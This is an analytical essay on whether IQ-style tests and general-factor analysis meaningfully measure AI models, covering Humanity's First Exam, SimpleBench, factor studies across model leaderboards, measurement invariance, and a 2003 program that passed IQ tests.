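On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind published a test made entirely of simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions in 20 subcategories, including arithmetic, everyday physics, following instructions and counting objects. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them (the answer is four). Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Of the 544 questions, 316 include a picture and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

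The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, and could solve every family when allowed four attempts. But when all 16 answers had to be right, they passed only 85.8% of the families on average. Faisal (2026) reports some of the individual results in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8% on single attempts and passing 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

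Astra's errors must have been concentrated in about ten of the 136 families, because it passed 92.4% of them. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed only 0.978<sup>16</sup> = 70%.

Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Since 58% of the questions have pictures, the error rate on those questions must be at least about twice the rate on text-only questions. Letting the models reason longer helped much less with visual errors than with errors in text and symbols.

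Human raters also took the exam's original questions. Faisal reports that at least three of four raters answered each one correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models made fewer mistakes on single attempts than the people did, although the models' figures also include the variations. People would not necessarily pass nearly all the families. If the raters' errors fell at random, they would get 16 answers right in a row only 0.908<sup>16</sup> = 21% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because some questions are more confusing than others, but measuring it would require raters to answer whole families repeatedly.

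A 90.8% success rate also gives these questions a variance of about 0.08, a third of the maximum, so many of them, unlike counting 13 pennies, could distinguish between people on an ordinary test. They would probably measure patience and attention to detail, which people sometimes lack when reading out the third letters of a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues chose their questions in a way that makes models look worse than they would on everyday questions in general. They started from mistakes people had shared on social media, and wrote new questions that were simple, relatable and shocking for a model to get wrong. They kept an original question only if any of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed it at least once in four attempts. That gives a question 20 chances to qualify. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the question qualifies 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> =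 64% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, it qualifies only 2% of the time.

This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, and IQ test makers do something similar when they discard questions that everyone gets right. But it means the exam can't be used to estimate how often models fail at simple tasks overall. The exam does show that such failures exist, that they are mostly visual, and that some models have far fewer of them than others.

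### A gap that closed

SimpleBench is an older benchmark of more than 200 multiple-choice questions that people find easier than models do. The questions cover space, time and social situations, and many are trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark's makers intended them to be challenging for the models of the time but relatively easy for people.

Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 76.4% in November 2025, and Claude Fable reached 81.9% by June 2026. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% in September 2026, above the human average.

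It is uncertain when the models overtook people, because the nine people answered only 25 questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points in each direction, so the true average for people like them could be from 79% to 88%. Claude Fable may have caught up in June, or Fable 5.1 may still have been slightly behind in September. In both cases, the 42-point gap of 2024 had closed or nearly closed within two years.

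For those two years, SimpleBench supported the view that models were clever only within narrow limits. When Claude Fable was less than two points behind, SimpleBench's page still attributed the gap to models' reliance on memorized knowledge and approximate reasoning. That explanation may have been right about o1-preview. But a gap that later models close is not a permanent limit of the technology, and later models could also close the gap in counting.

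### Speed and memory span

IQ tests also have the opposite problem. Some subtests are very good at separating people but trivial for a computer.

Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Roughly half the people who try a string of that length succeed, which makes it close to the ideal difficulty for a test. Digit span counts towards an IQ because people who can hold more digits in mind also tend to reason better, perhaps because reasoning requires keeping several things in mind at once.

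A language model doesn't have to hold the digits in mind this way because they remain in its input while it writes the answer. The task is closer to copying from a page, and an examiner who caught a person doing that would discard the result. The newest Gemini models' perfect scores on strings of 1,600 characters therefore don't show whether the models can keep track of a long argument, although the two abilities are related in people.

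Speed is even less informative. A short program could match thousands of symbols in a fraction of a second on Coding, the timed symbol-matching subtest, without understanding anything. A language model's speed also depends on the chips it runs on, so moving it to chips twice as fast would raise its processing speed score without changing its answers.

Top scores on these subtests can raise a composite. Suppose an AI system got the average scaled score of 10 on five of the WAIS-5's seven subtests and the maximum of 19 on Digit Sequencing and Coding. Its total would be 88, which is 18 points above the human average. With the standard deviation of 15.9 estimated earlier, that gives an IQ of 117. In a person, a score of 117 usually reflects above-average reasoning, but this system's reasoning would be average.

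Speed matters to people who use AI models, but they can look at it separately. Roboflow lists the time per picture next to the accuracy, and Claude Fable 5.2 took about 8 seconds while Gemini 4 Neon took 23. These times are more useful to a buyer than a processing speed index of 150, which would only show that both models are faster than people.

### Poor eyesight or missing abilities

When a model miscounts the things in a picture, some people think it lacks a basic ability, and that its successes at harder tasks must rest on something other than real understanding. Others think the model has something like poor eyesight, which is no more evidence of poor reasoning than a mathematician's short-sightedness is evidence of bad proofs.

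The studies of counting provide evidence for both. Pang and colleagues' small model had all the information it needed about the stones, which suggests a narrow fault in one connection. But it also failed to apply a rule it seemed to know. It couldn't go from 49 stones to 50 without further training, as anyone who understands counting can, and its counting of text broke down in the same way at 100, just beyond the range of its training. It had apparently learned which answers go with which inputs, not how to count. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers changed when it counted in a different order, which is also hard to explain as a problem with vision.

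For the leading models of late 2026, the case for poor eyesight is stronger. Most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam are visual, and extra reasoning does little to correct them, as expected if the model reasons from a wrong description of the picture. TrackingAI's 2025 results fit this too, since o1 Pro scored 36 points higher when a person had put the puzzles into words. Gemini 3.7 Flash also counted consistently whatever the order. However, poor eyesight can't explain the other 27% of errors on the exam. Kelly and colleagues found that longer reasoning helps much more with errors in text and symbols, which makes these errors look more like carelessness than missing abilities.

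On the narrow reading, the models' errors don't cast doubt on their results in mathematics and programming, but an IQ score still doesn't have its usual meaning when applied to them. A warehouse manager who hires someone with an IQ of 130 can assume that the person can count the screws in a bin. The same score doesn't justify that assumption about an AI model, whatever causes its errors.

Rojas points out that small error rates also add up when a model works without supervision. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and one error spoils the result, a 23-step job will fail about half the time. A high average on difficult problems doesn't compensate for this.

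Licensing authorities check drivers' eyesight separately and don't let a candidate make up for failing that check with a high score on the theory test. A company that wants an AI model to count stock could do the same by setting a minimum score for counting and considering other abilities only in the models that reach it.

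## Whether AI systems have a general factor of ability

If the AI models that were best at mathematics were also the best at coding, translation and counting, a buyer could rank them with one number and lose little information. Checking each skill separately makes more sense when one ability is a poor guide to another. Psychologists defend the full-scale IQ in people on the ground that human abilities are correlated. Correlated abilities in AI models would also weaken Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to single scales. According to Ilić and Gignac, a reliable general factor across AI models would justify comparing them by an overall score.

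This is the best argument for a single number, and researchers can test it by giving many models the same set of tests.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per test. The scores below are invented percentages of correct answers, and the last row is only for comparison.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Reading clocks |
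|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 35 | 4 |
| Model B | 35 | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| Model C | 50 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Model D | 65 | 65 | 60 | 12 |
| Model E | 80 | 70 | 70 | 16 |
| *Average adult* | *30* | *10* | *30* | *90* |

A researcher first rescales each test's column of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes differences in how hard the tests are. The researcher then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. Here the six correlations run from 0.89 to 0.99. The next step is to find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Its variance in this table is 3.82. The four rescaled columns have a total variance of 4, so the component accounts for 96% of the variation.

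If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*

Even four unrelated tests would give 25%, so this method flatters small sets of tests. Factor analysis in the strict sense avoids the problem by assuming that

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

where *x* is a model's list of scores, *f* is its standing on one or more factors, and *L* contains the loadings, which state how strongly each test depends on each factor. The last term, *e*, covers everything peculiar to a single test, such as luck or odd wording. Five tests that all correlate at 0.5 give 60% by the first method and 50% by the second, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.

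A strong general factor is compatible with a serious weakness that every model shares. Model E has the best clock-reading score in the table, 16%, while the average adult gets 90%. Clock-reading still correlates at 0.98 with the general component, more closely than science does. Models that are better at mathematics also read clocks slightly better, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Adding 80 points to every model's clock score would leave the component unchanged. If all five models had scored zero, the clock scores would have no variance and the researcher would have to drop them.

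The calculation doesn't use the adult's scores either. A model's score on the factor is how far it is from the average of the other models in the table, so the score changes when someone adds better ones. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts 19 models on a scale of this kind, where Llama 2 70B Chat scores 0, GPT-4 scores 58 and o1-preview scores 100. Converting the 58 into an IQ would require giving people the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index also combines many benchmarks into one scale for models, and its scores aren't IQs either.

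### One factor or several

The earliest of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors rather than one. It analyzed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, a little above the usual figure for people. The three factors, chosen by a method that balances accuracy against simplicity, together explained 82% of the variation. They correspond roughly to comprehension (33%), predicting the next word of a text (31%) and reasoning (17%).

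With only 29 models, the three factors are uncertain, and the statistical fit was poor. The reasoning factor depends heavily on two versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 standard deviations above the mean. The next best model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 were below average. The two InstructGPT models account for nearly four fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores. The three factors also correlated with each other, at 0.22 to 0.51. Psychologists take correlations between people's broad abilities as evidence of a general factor above them, so Burnell and colleagues' result doesn't rule one out.

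Ilić and Gignac studied far more models. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They used 12 tests of school and professional knowledge, reading, mathematics and common sense. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They had expected to find four broad abilities from the CHC model beneath the general factor, but the data supported only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge and reading.

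Both the average correlation and the general factor's share are higher in models than in people. One reason is that the tests were very reliable because they were long. The median test had 300 questions, which would exhaust a person. For the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was lower, at 0.63. The tests were also very similar. Three of them, on ethics, health and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, so they were almost the same test. None of the tests covered spatial ability, memory span or speed. Wechsler's verbal subtests are therefore a fairer comparison than a full IQ test, and they correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 in people. The models' average correlation is still higher than that, but by a much smaller margin.

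Later studies with other tests have also found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found one that explained 81.5% of the variation among 83 models on creative tasks in six domains. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90%. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70%, but two smaller factors also explained more than they would in random data.

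It is therefore wrong to read each benchmark on a leaderboard as a measure of a separate ability, though this is common. *AI Cartography* (2026) calls that assumption naive and uses it only as a baseline. It is harder to explain why the scores are correlated.

### Newer, larger and related models

Tables of AI models often mix systems from different years, and developers have made the newer ones better at nearly everything. That alone would produce a general factor, even if mathematical skill did nothing to help a model code. Similarly, primary school children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have been reading for longer. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age.

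Krakauer tested this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against the models' release dates. Release date explained 47% of the variation on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. Krakauer then repeated the analysis on the variation that release dates did not explain. The share explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations remained positive, so progress over time accounted for only part of the general factor.

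Size has a similar effect. Early language models had far fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model's network, than recent ones. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how performance improves as developers add parameters, training data and computing power. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, compares them with the factor models psychologists use. Factor models leave out size, which nobody has to consider when testing people. Scaling laws include it but treat a benchmark score as if it measured an ability without error.

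Kearns used results from 4,395 models on 19 tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the number of parameters *n*:

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*α*(log *n* − *β*)</sup>)

Here *c* is the score from pure guessing, *β* sets how large a model must be to do well, and *α* sets how steeply scores rise with size. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores that size predicted. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concludes that the general factor, including the one Ilić and Gignac reported, is best explained as a stand-in for size.

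The thesis's own results don't support such a strong conclusion. A correlation of 0.48 after removing the effect of size is about as high as the average correlation between mental tests in people. Size also left about half of the differences on the dominant factor unexplained. The change to an S-shaped scale seems to have broken up this factor, and size had little to do with it, although Kearns argues that including size in the factor model revealed the factor as an illusion. In a version that used the S-shaped scale and left size out, the factor had already split into three, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation. Adding size changed these figures to 41%, 36% and 14%.

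Kearns also tried to predict how the best fifth of models would do on a task left out of the analysis. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. Kearns's combined model, which lets size influence several underlying abilities, had an error of 1.16 and beat size alone on all 19 tasks. A method using principal components had an error of 1.47, but its difference from the combined model could easily be due to chance. A model's results on other tasks therefore add a lot of information beyond its size.

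Some of that information may still reflect how much a developer invested in the model. A small model trained on more and better data can outperform a larger one, and Kearns had no measure of data or training quality. But this doesn't clearly count against the general factor. If good training improves every ability, an overall score still summarizes the result, just as a general factor in people would still be useful if it came partly from good schooling. The only mistake would be to conclude that the models contain a single mechanism for thinking. Krakauer likewise distinguishes a general factor as a statistical pattern from a general factor as a cause.

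Shared ancestry is harder to correct for. Anyone can take a published model, train it a little further and submit it to a leaderboard under a new name. The 4,576 models on the leaderboard that Kearns used had only 64 architectures. To find near-duplicates, Ilić and Gignac removed models of the same size with similar names, but models with shared ancestry can have different names. Their results were much the same with 591 models as with 2,415, which suggests that near-duplicates had little effect but doesn't show how many of the 591 were independent. Even unrelated models learn from much of the same internet text. Companies also tend not to release models that do badly in internal tests, so published models aren't a representative sample.

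Whether a general factor appears depends heavily on which systems researchers include. If the invented table also had a specialized program that scored 100% in mathematics and zero in everything else, the correlation between mathematics and coding would fall from 0.98 to −0.14. Ilić and Gignac found their factor in language models made in broadly similar ways, so it may not hold for AI systems in general.

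### Tests that developers don't train for

Benchmarks aren't a random sample of tasks. Developers know which benchmarks buyers and journalists look at, and they try to improve on all of them at once. A pupil whose parents pay for tutors in five subjects may get better marks in all five, even if learning one subject doesn't help with the others. Similarly, a company with enough money can raise its models' scores in mathematics, coding and science together.

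Tests that developers don't try to score well on offer a partial check on the benchmark studies. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 tasks from psychology laboratories to 54 models with downloadable weights. One task is to name the color in which a word is printed while ignoring the word, and another is to recall lists of words. The scores shared two dimensions. The first explained 39% of the variation, far less than in the benchmark studies, and was closely related to model size.

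Hou and colleagues also grouped the tasks as psychologists do, under headings such as working memory and cognitive control, and used a model family's scores on some tasks to predict its scores on others in the same group. The predictions were no more accurate than those from random groups of the same size. This result and the failure of Ilić and Gignac's four-ability model suggest that the broad abilities psychologists find in people are not a reliable guide to how abilities are organized in language models.

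The 39% may understate how general the models' abilities are, because some of the tasks measured differences between models poorly. In a task about betting on one's own answers, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet, so scores on it could hardly correlate with scores on other tasks. Still, 39% is far enough below 75% or 90% to suggest that using popular benchmarks makes the general factor look stronger than it is.

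Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, provides direct evidence that one ability can improve while another gets worse. Burnell and colleagues found that models with this training did better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). Few users care about predicting ordinary text, so developers accept the loss, and the benchmarks they advertise don't show it.

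### The effect of reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since then because companies have begun to specialize. The evidence comes from separate analyses of the periods before and after o1's release, using four benchmarks: two of mathematics, one of general knowledge and one of programming.

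| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Comparing models from the same few months is a good way to remove the effect of time. But the final figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that it can't confirm a change. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average by chance. Even with seven models, when Krakauer shuffled the scores, one shuffle in twenty produced a share of 64% or more.

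The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on 15 models and may have a simpler explanation than specialization. By 2024 the leading models were correctly answering most of the questions on several of these benchmarks. When scores bunch near a ceiling, chance and mislabeled answers cause more of the remaining differences, and the correlations shrink even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before. The larger studies published in 2026, with 156 and 83 models, still found factors of 75% and 81.5%.

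Krakauer also reports that abilities trade off against each other once the general factor is removed. On the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and their average was −0.24. This pattern comes almost entirely from the arithmetic of removing the factor. When five tests depend about equally on a component, subtracting it leaves scores that add up to roughly zero for every model, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. The average correlation must therefore be about −1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25, regardless of the models' abilities.

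After the subtraction, competition mathematics still correlated with expert-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This pattern fits the idea that working through hard problems and carrying out routine steps are partly separate skills, but nineteen models are too few to be sure.

### Achievement or intelligence

Even without these problems, a general factor would not show that the models are intelligent. Ilić and Gignac call theirs "artificial general ability" to leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement. Gignac and Eva Szodorai had earlier defined an AI system's intelligence by how well it can do on new tasks. A model that answers questions like those in its training data has shown achievement, or expertise, like a student who has practiced on ten years of past exams.

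Both explanations predict a general factor. If some students have done ten times as much homework as others in every subject, their marks will correlate across subjects whether or not they differ in reasoning ability. The 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study can't separate the two explanations because most of the tests draw on knowledge covered in the models' training data. Ilić and Gignac admit that none of their tests was a good measure of fluid reasoning. Unfamiliar problems are better evidence, and models have since solved some that no textbook could have prepared them for, such as the disproof of the general Jacobian conjecture. That result is hard to call achievement in Gignac's sense, but a single result in one field doesn't measure general ability.

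In 2011, after IBM's Watson system beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to have intelligence researchers build a new set of tests that would give a computer "an actual IQ score". The challenge had two levels. On the first, programmers could supply data and add methods for organizing it afterwards, much as IBM had prepared Watson for the quiz. On the second, they had to supply all the methods before the data, and the computer had to organize the information itself, as people do. Detterman would count only success on the second level as true intelligence.

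The computer scientists David Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo did not think this challenge was demanding enough. In a 2012 reply, quoted in an essay by the pseudonymous writer Curmudgeon's Corner in the magazine *Aporia*, they pointed out that fairly simple programs can pass IQ tests. The challenge might therefore "just work as a sophisticated CAPTCHA", like the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots.

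Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models have partly met Detterman's second level. Developers choose a learning method, supply an enormous amount of text, and leave the model to find the patterns. However, Detterman also wanted tests that were new to the computer and written by experts on human intelligence. Lott's offline questions come closer to this than public benchmarks do, but they cover only one kind of puzzle.

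Curmudgeon's Corner argues that language models fail a deeper requirement, which the psychologist Charles Spearman called the "indifference of the indicator". Spearman held that every mental task measures *g* to some degree, so it hardly matters which tasks a tester picks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could not have answered even the trivia questions that Kasparov presumably could. According to the essay, a language model that debugs code well but writes a poor legal brief has a milder form of the same defect.

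The example of the legal brief confuses being equally good at everything with Spearman's principle, which is about whether different tests rank test-takers in the same order. The five invented models at the start would satisfy the principle even though all of them are very bad at reading clocks. The proper check is to compute a general score from each of two sets of tests that have nothing in common and see whether the scores agree. In people they agree almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.95 in research that Krakauer cites.

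*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* comes closest to doing this for AI models. It compared ten models' average results on 11 standard benchmarks with their results on three adapted clinical tests: matrix puzzles, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and the card-sorting task. The combined clinical score correlated with the benchmark average at 0.86, which is high, but with only ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97.

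Scores on the matrix puzzles in picture form correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09, but with so few models the true correlation could be moderately high, or negative. Psychologists regard such puzzles as one of the best single measures of *g* in people, and TrackingAI bases its IQ scores on them. The same puzzles correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns, though only six models had results on both. If larger samples confirm these figures, a model's score on picture puzzles would be a good guide only to how it does on other picture puzzles.

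## Whether the same test score means the same thing for a machine

The factor studies compare AI models with one another, but an IQ score compares a model with people. That comparison makes sense only if the score reflects the same ability in both. Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare native speakers with immigrants, or today's teenagers with their grandparents, and have developed ways to check whether a test works the same way in two groups.

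### Equal ability, equal chances

Measurement invariance is the condition that test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to. The psychologist William Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation holds if, once you know someone's ability, knowing their group doesn't help you predict their score. The groups can still have different average scores. If one school teaches mathematics better than another, its pupils will get higher marks even on a fair exam. Invariance fails if pupils who are equally good at mathematics get different marks, for instance because one school's pupils saw the exam in advance.

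Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers use a model of how ability produces scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the usual version, in which the score on question or subtest *i* is

*x*<sub>i</sub> = *α*<sub>i</sub> + *λ*<sub>i</sub>*ξ* + *ε*<sub>i</sub>

*ξ* is ability, with the average set at zero, and *α* is the expected score for someone of average ability. The loading *λ* is how many points each unit of ability adds, and *ε* is everything else that affects the score, such as luck. Researchers estimate *α* and *λ* separately in each group, then force them to be equal across groups and check whether the model fits the data clearly worse.

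Suppose that in one group the values for a vocabulary subtest are *α* = 10 and *λ* = 2. If a second group has the same *λ* but an *α* of 8, everyone in it scores 2 points lower than equally able people in the first. If *α* is the same but *λ* is 1, people of average ability score 10 in both groups, but someone one unit above average scores 11 instead of 12. Researchers want both values to match before they compare the groups' averages.

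This method needs many test-takers from each group and a common scale for ability. Researchers usually get that scale by assuming that at least one question works the same way in both groups. That assumption is reasonable for Dutch adults born twenty years apart, but it isn't obvious which question would work the same way for people and language models.

### Tests that changed between generations

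The Flynn effect, the long rise in IQ test results, is a good test case. If a test is invariant across generations, higher scores mean that people have become better at whatever the test measures. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked this for five tests, using data such as Dutch results on Wechsler's adult test from 1967 to 1999. They concluded that invariance was "untenable", because on some subtests equally able people from different generations got different scores.

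Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, looked for the reason in the test questions. They studied tests in which people continue a series of letters or months. In the series *mqnqoqpqqq*, every second letter is *q* and the others follow the alphabet, so the next letter is *r*. The series *abbacddceff* is more abstract, because one has to notice that *e* plays the same part in the third group of letters as *a* does in the first. The next letter is *e*. Fox and Mitchum compared people of the same age from generations only 20 years apart. The later generation was better at abstract matching than people from the earlier one with the same overall ability, so two people could get the same total score with different mixtures of skills.

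The gains also don't look like a simple rise in *g*. *To g or Not to g?* analyzes the results of 1,187 children who took Wechsler's tests between 1957 and 1999. If *g* alone had risen, scores should have risen most on the subtests most closely related to it. Instead, scores on the nonverbal subtests rose more than their relation to *g* would predict, and scores on the verbal ones rose less.

Invariance sometimes holds. A test of reasoning with figures was fully invariant across German students tested in 2012, 2018 and 2022, while scores fell by about 5 IQ points a decade. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* therefore treats the fall as a real loss of ability.

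Researchers can meet the standard, but they can't take it for granted even among people who went to school in the same country a few decades apart. They have much less reason to assume it for a language model. Still, a failure of invariance doesn't make a score worthless. Test makers deal with a small bias, such as two points, by collecting new norms, but the biases could be much larger with AI systems.

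### What is different when a model takes the test

Leaked questions are the simplest problem. Suppose a model can solve 18 of Mensa Norway's 35 puzzles by reasoning, which is an IQ of 100 on Lott's scale, but its training data happened to contain the answers to ten of them. It will get those ten right and about 13 of the other 25, for an IQ of about 115. A person with the same reasoning ability who hasn't seen the answers gets 100. Lott's offline questions are meant to prevent this.

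Even when the questions are secret, a developer can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. Practice raises people's scores too, which is one reason publishers sell Wechsler's tests only to qualified professionals. Most people in a norm sample have hardly practiced, so the norms show how rare a score is among beginners. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can give every model the same extra training on a task before testing it, which they can't do with people. That would make the models easier to compare with one another, but comparing them with unpracticed people would still be unfair.

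Putting the puzzles into words also changes the task. A commenter on the LessWrong post *There is no IQ for AI* notes that nobody gives a blind child the ordinary SAT, since braille versions exist. Braille is a fair adjustment for a history exam because knowing history doesn't require sight. In a visual puzzle, though, finding the features that matter is part of the problem. On Fox and Mitchum's theory, a puzzle is difficult when corresponding objects don't look alike. Someone who describes a small black ring and a large striped disk as "two circles" has already done some of the matching for the model.

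People also take the test under a time limit, which for Mensa Norway works out at 43 seconds a puzzle. A person who would solve 28 puzzles with unlimited time but solves only 24 before time runs out gets an IQ of 118 on Lott's scale, while a model that solves the same 28 with no limit gets 130. This is the easiest problem to fix, because a test maker could collect new norms from people without a time limit. Models also don't get tired. But the easy puzzles at the start of such a test teach people the rules that the harder ones combine, and a model that sees each puzzle in a fresh session can't learn from them.

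It is harder to deal with a machine that reaches the right answers by a method that works for almost nothing else.

### The program that passed IQ tests in 2003

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes such a machine. Pritika Sanghi wrote the program, roughly 960 lines of code, in about a quarter of a semester as an undergraduate at Monash University in Australia.

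The program searched each question for keywords such as "next", "number" and "sequence" to identify its type. For a number series, it then tried a few standard rules. Given 3, 6, 12, 24, it would find that each number is double the one before and answer 48. It used brute force on word puzzles. To find two letters that complete *ma*, *fa* and *chara*, it could search a list of 25,143 words until it found that *de* makes *made*, *fade* and *charade*.

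Sanghi and Dowe's program could answer only a few kinds of question. They had sketched methods for questions about directions, comparisons, codes and number grids, but had not yet programmed them. They also had to retype most questions in a form the program could read. For questions it couldn't take at all, such as those with pictures, they gave it the average score from guessing, which is a quarter of a point if there are four options.

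Its average IQ on 12 tests was 96, close to the human average. Eight of the tests came from the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and it scored between 95 and 112.5 on those. It scored 84, 60 and 59 on three of the other four. If Eysenck's eight tests count as one, the average falls to 83.

The spread of the program's scores is more revealing than their average. Wechsler's tests for adults and for children correlate at 0.87, so a person's scores on the two typically differ by less than 8 points. The program's best and worst scores were more than 53 points apart. Sanghi and Dowe themselves wrote that it would be abnormal for a test-taker to do very well on one IQ test and very badly on another. A person who scores 107 on one of Eysenck's tests can understand a slightly reworded question, while a small change in format could make this program fail.

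In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) point out that psychologists have refined IQ tests for over a century to work well on people, and that the tests can leave out abilities nearly all people share. They argue that testers can't safely assume machines have those abilities, because a machine can behave in any way that someone is able to program. It could even fail the easy questions and solve the hard ones.

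They also argue that no "normative population of machines" exists, so the idea of an average machine makes no sense. Without a population, nobody can calculate how hard a question is for machines or how closely it relates to a general factor (*g*). Human figures can't be used instead, because a short program could complete a series, a task closely related to *g* in people. Computers of the time were also so bad at reading distorted letters that websites used the task to keep bots out, even though it probably has little to do with *g*.

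Hernández-Orallo had earlier tried to avoid the problem by defining difficulty mathematically. In the C-test, the difficulty of a series depends on the length of the shortest program that can generate it. People's results on the C-test correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but Sanghi's program did slightly better than people on the test.

The 2003 program proves that a machine can get an average IQ score without much general ability, but not that language models do so. Language models can understand rephrased questions, write code and summarize contracts, which a list of number rules couldn't do. The wider the range of tasks a system can handle, the less likely its score is to come from a few tricks.

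Psychologists sometimes look at which questions a person got right, because someone who misses the easy ones and solves the hard ones may have copied or guessed. TrackingAI could do a similar check without a population of machines, by comparing each model's right and wrong answers with those of people who have the same total. If the model's pattern would be very rare among those people, its IQ shouldn't be read in the usual way. A normal pattern would be some evidence that it can be, though the model might still solve the questions by a different method than people do.

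### The argument for abandoning human tests

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests to measure traits such as intelligence and personality in AI systems. They call this practice an "ontological error" and compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot is dead.

Their argument starts from the premise that a psychological test is a calibrated instrument and not just a list of questions, because test makers choose and score the questions according to how a particular population answers them. This is plainly true of IQ tests. The 70-year-old woman in Pearson's example would score about 10 IQ points lower if the norms came from younger adults.

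They also argue that a language model doesn't belong to the population on which the test makers did this work, so the loadings may differ. As evidence, they gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive and "finds clever ways to do things". In people, this item has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness explains 36% (0.60²) of the variation in the answers. In GPT-4's answers, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained about 6% of the variation, and the item was related almost as closely to neuroticism.

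This example is weaker than the general point, because running one model 100 times is much like giving one person the same questionnaire 100 times. The answers will vary a little, but there's no reason for that variation to resemble the differences between people. GPT-4's answers to 18 of the items didn't vary at all. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and they report that other ways of creating variation didn't produce invariance either. A better test would need many independent models, but most of the thousands on public leaderboards descend from a few originals.

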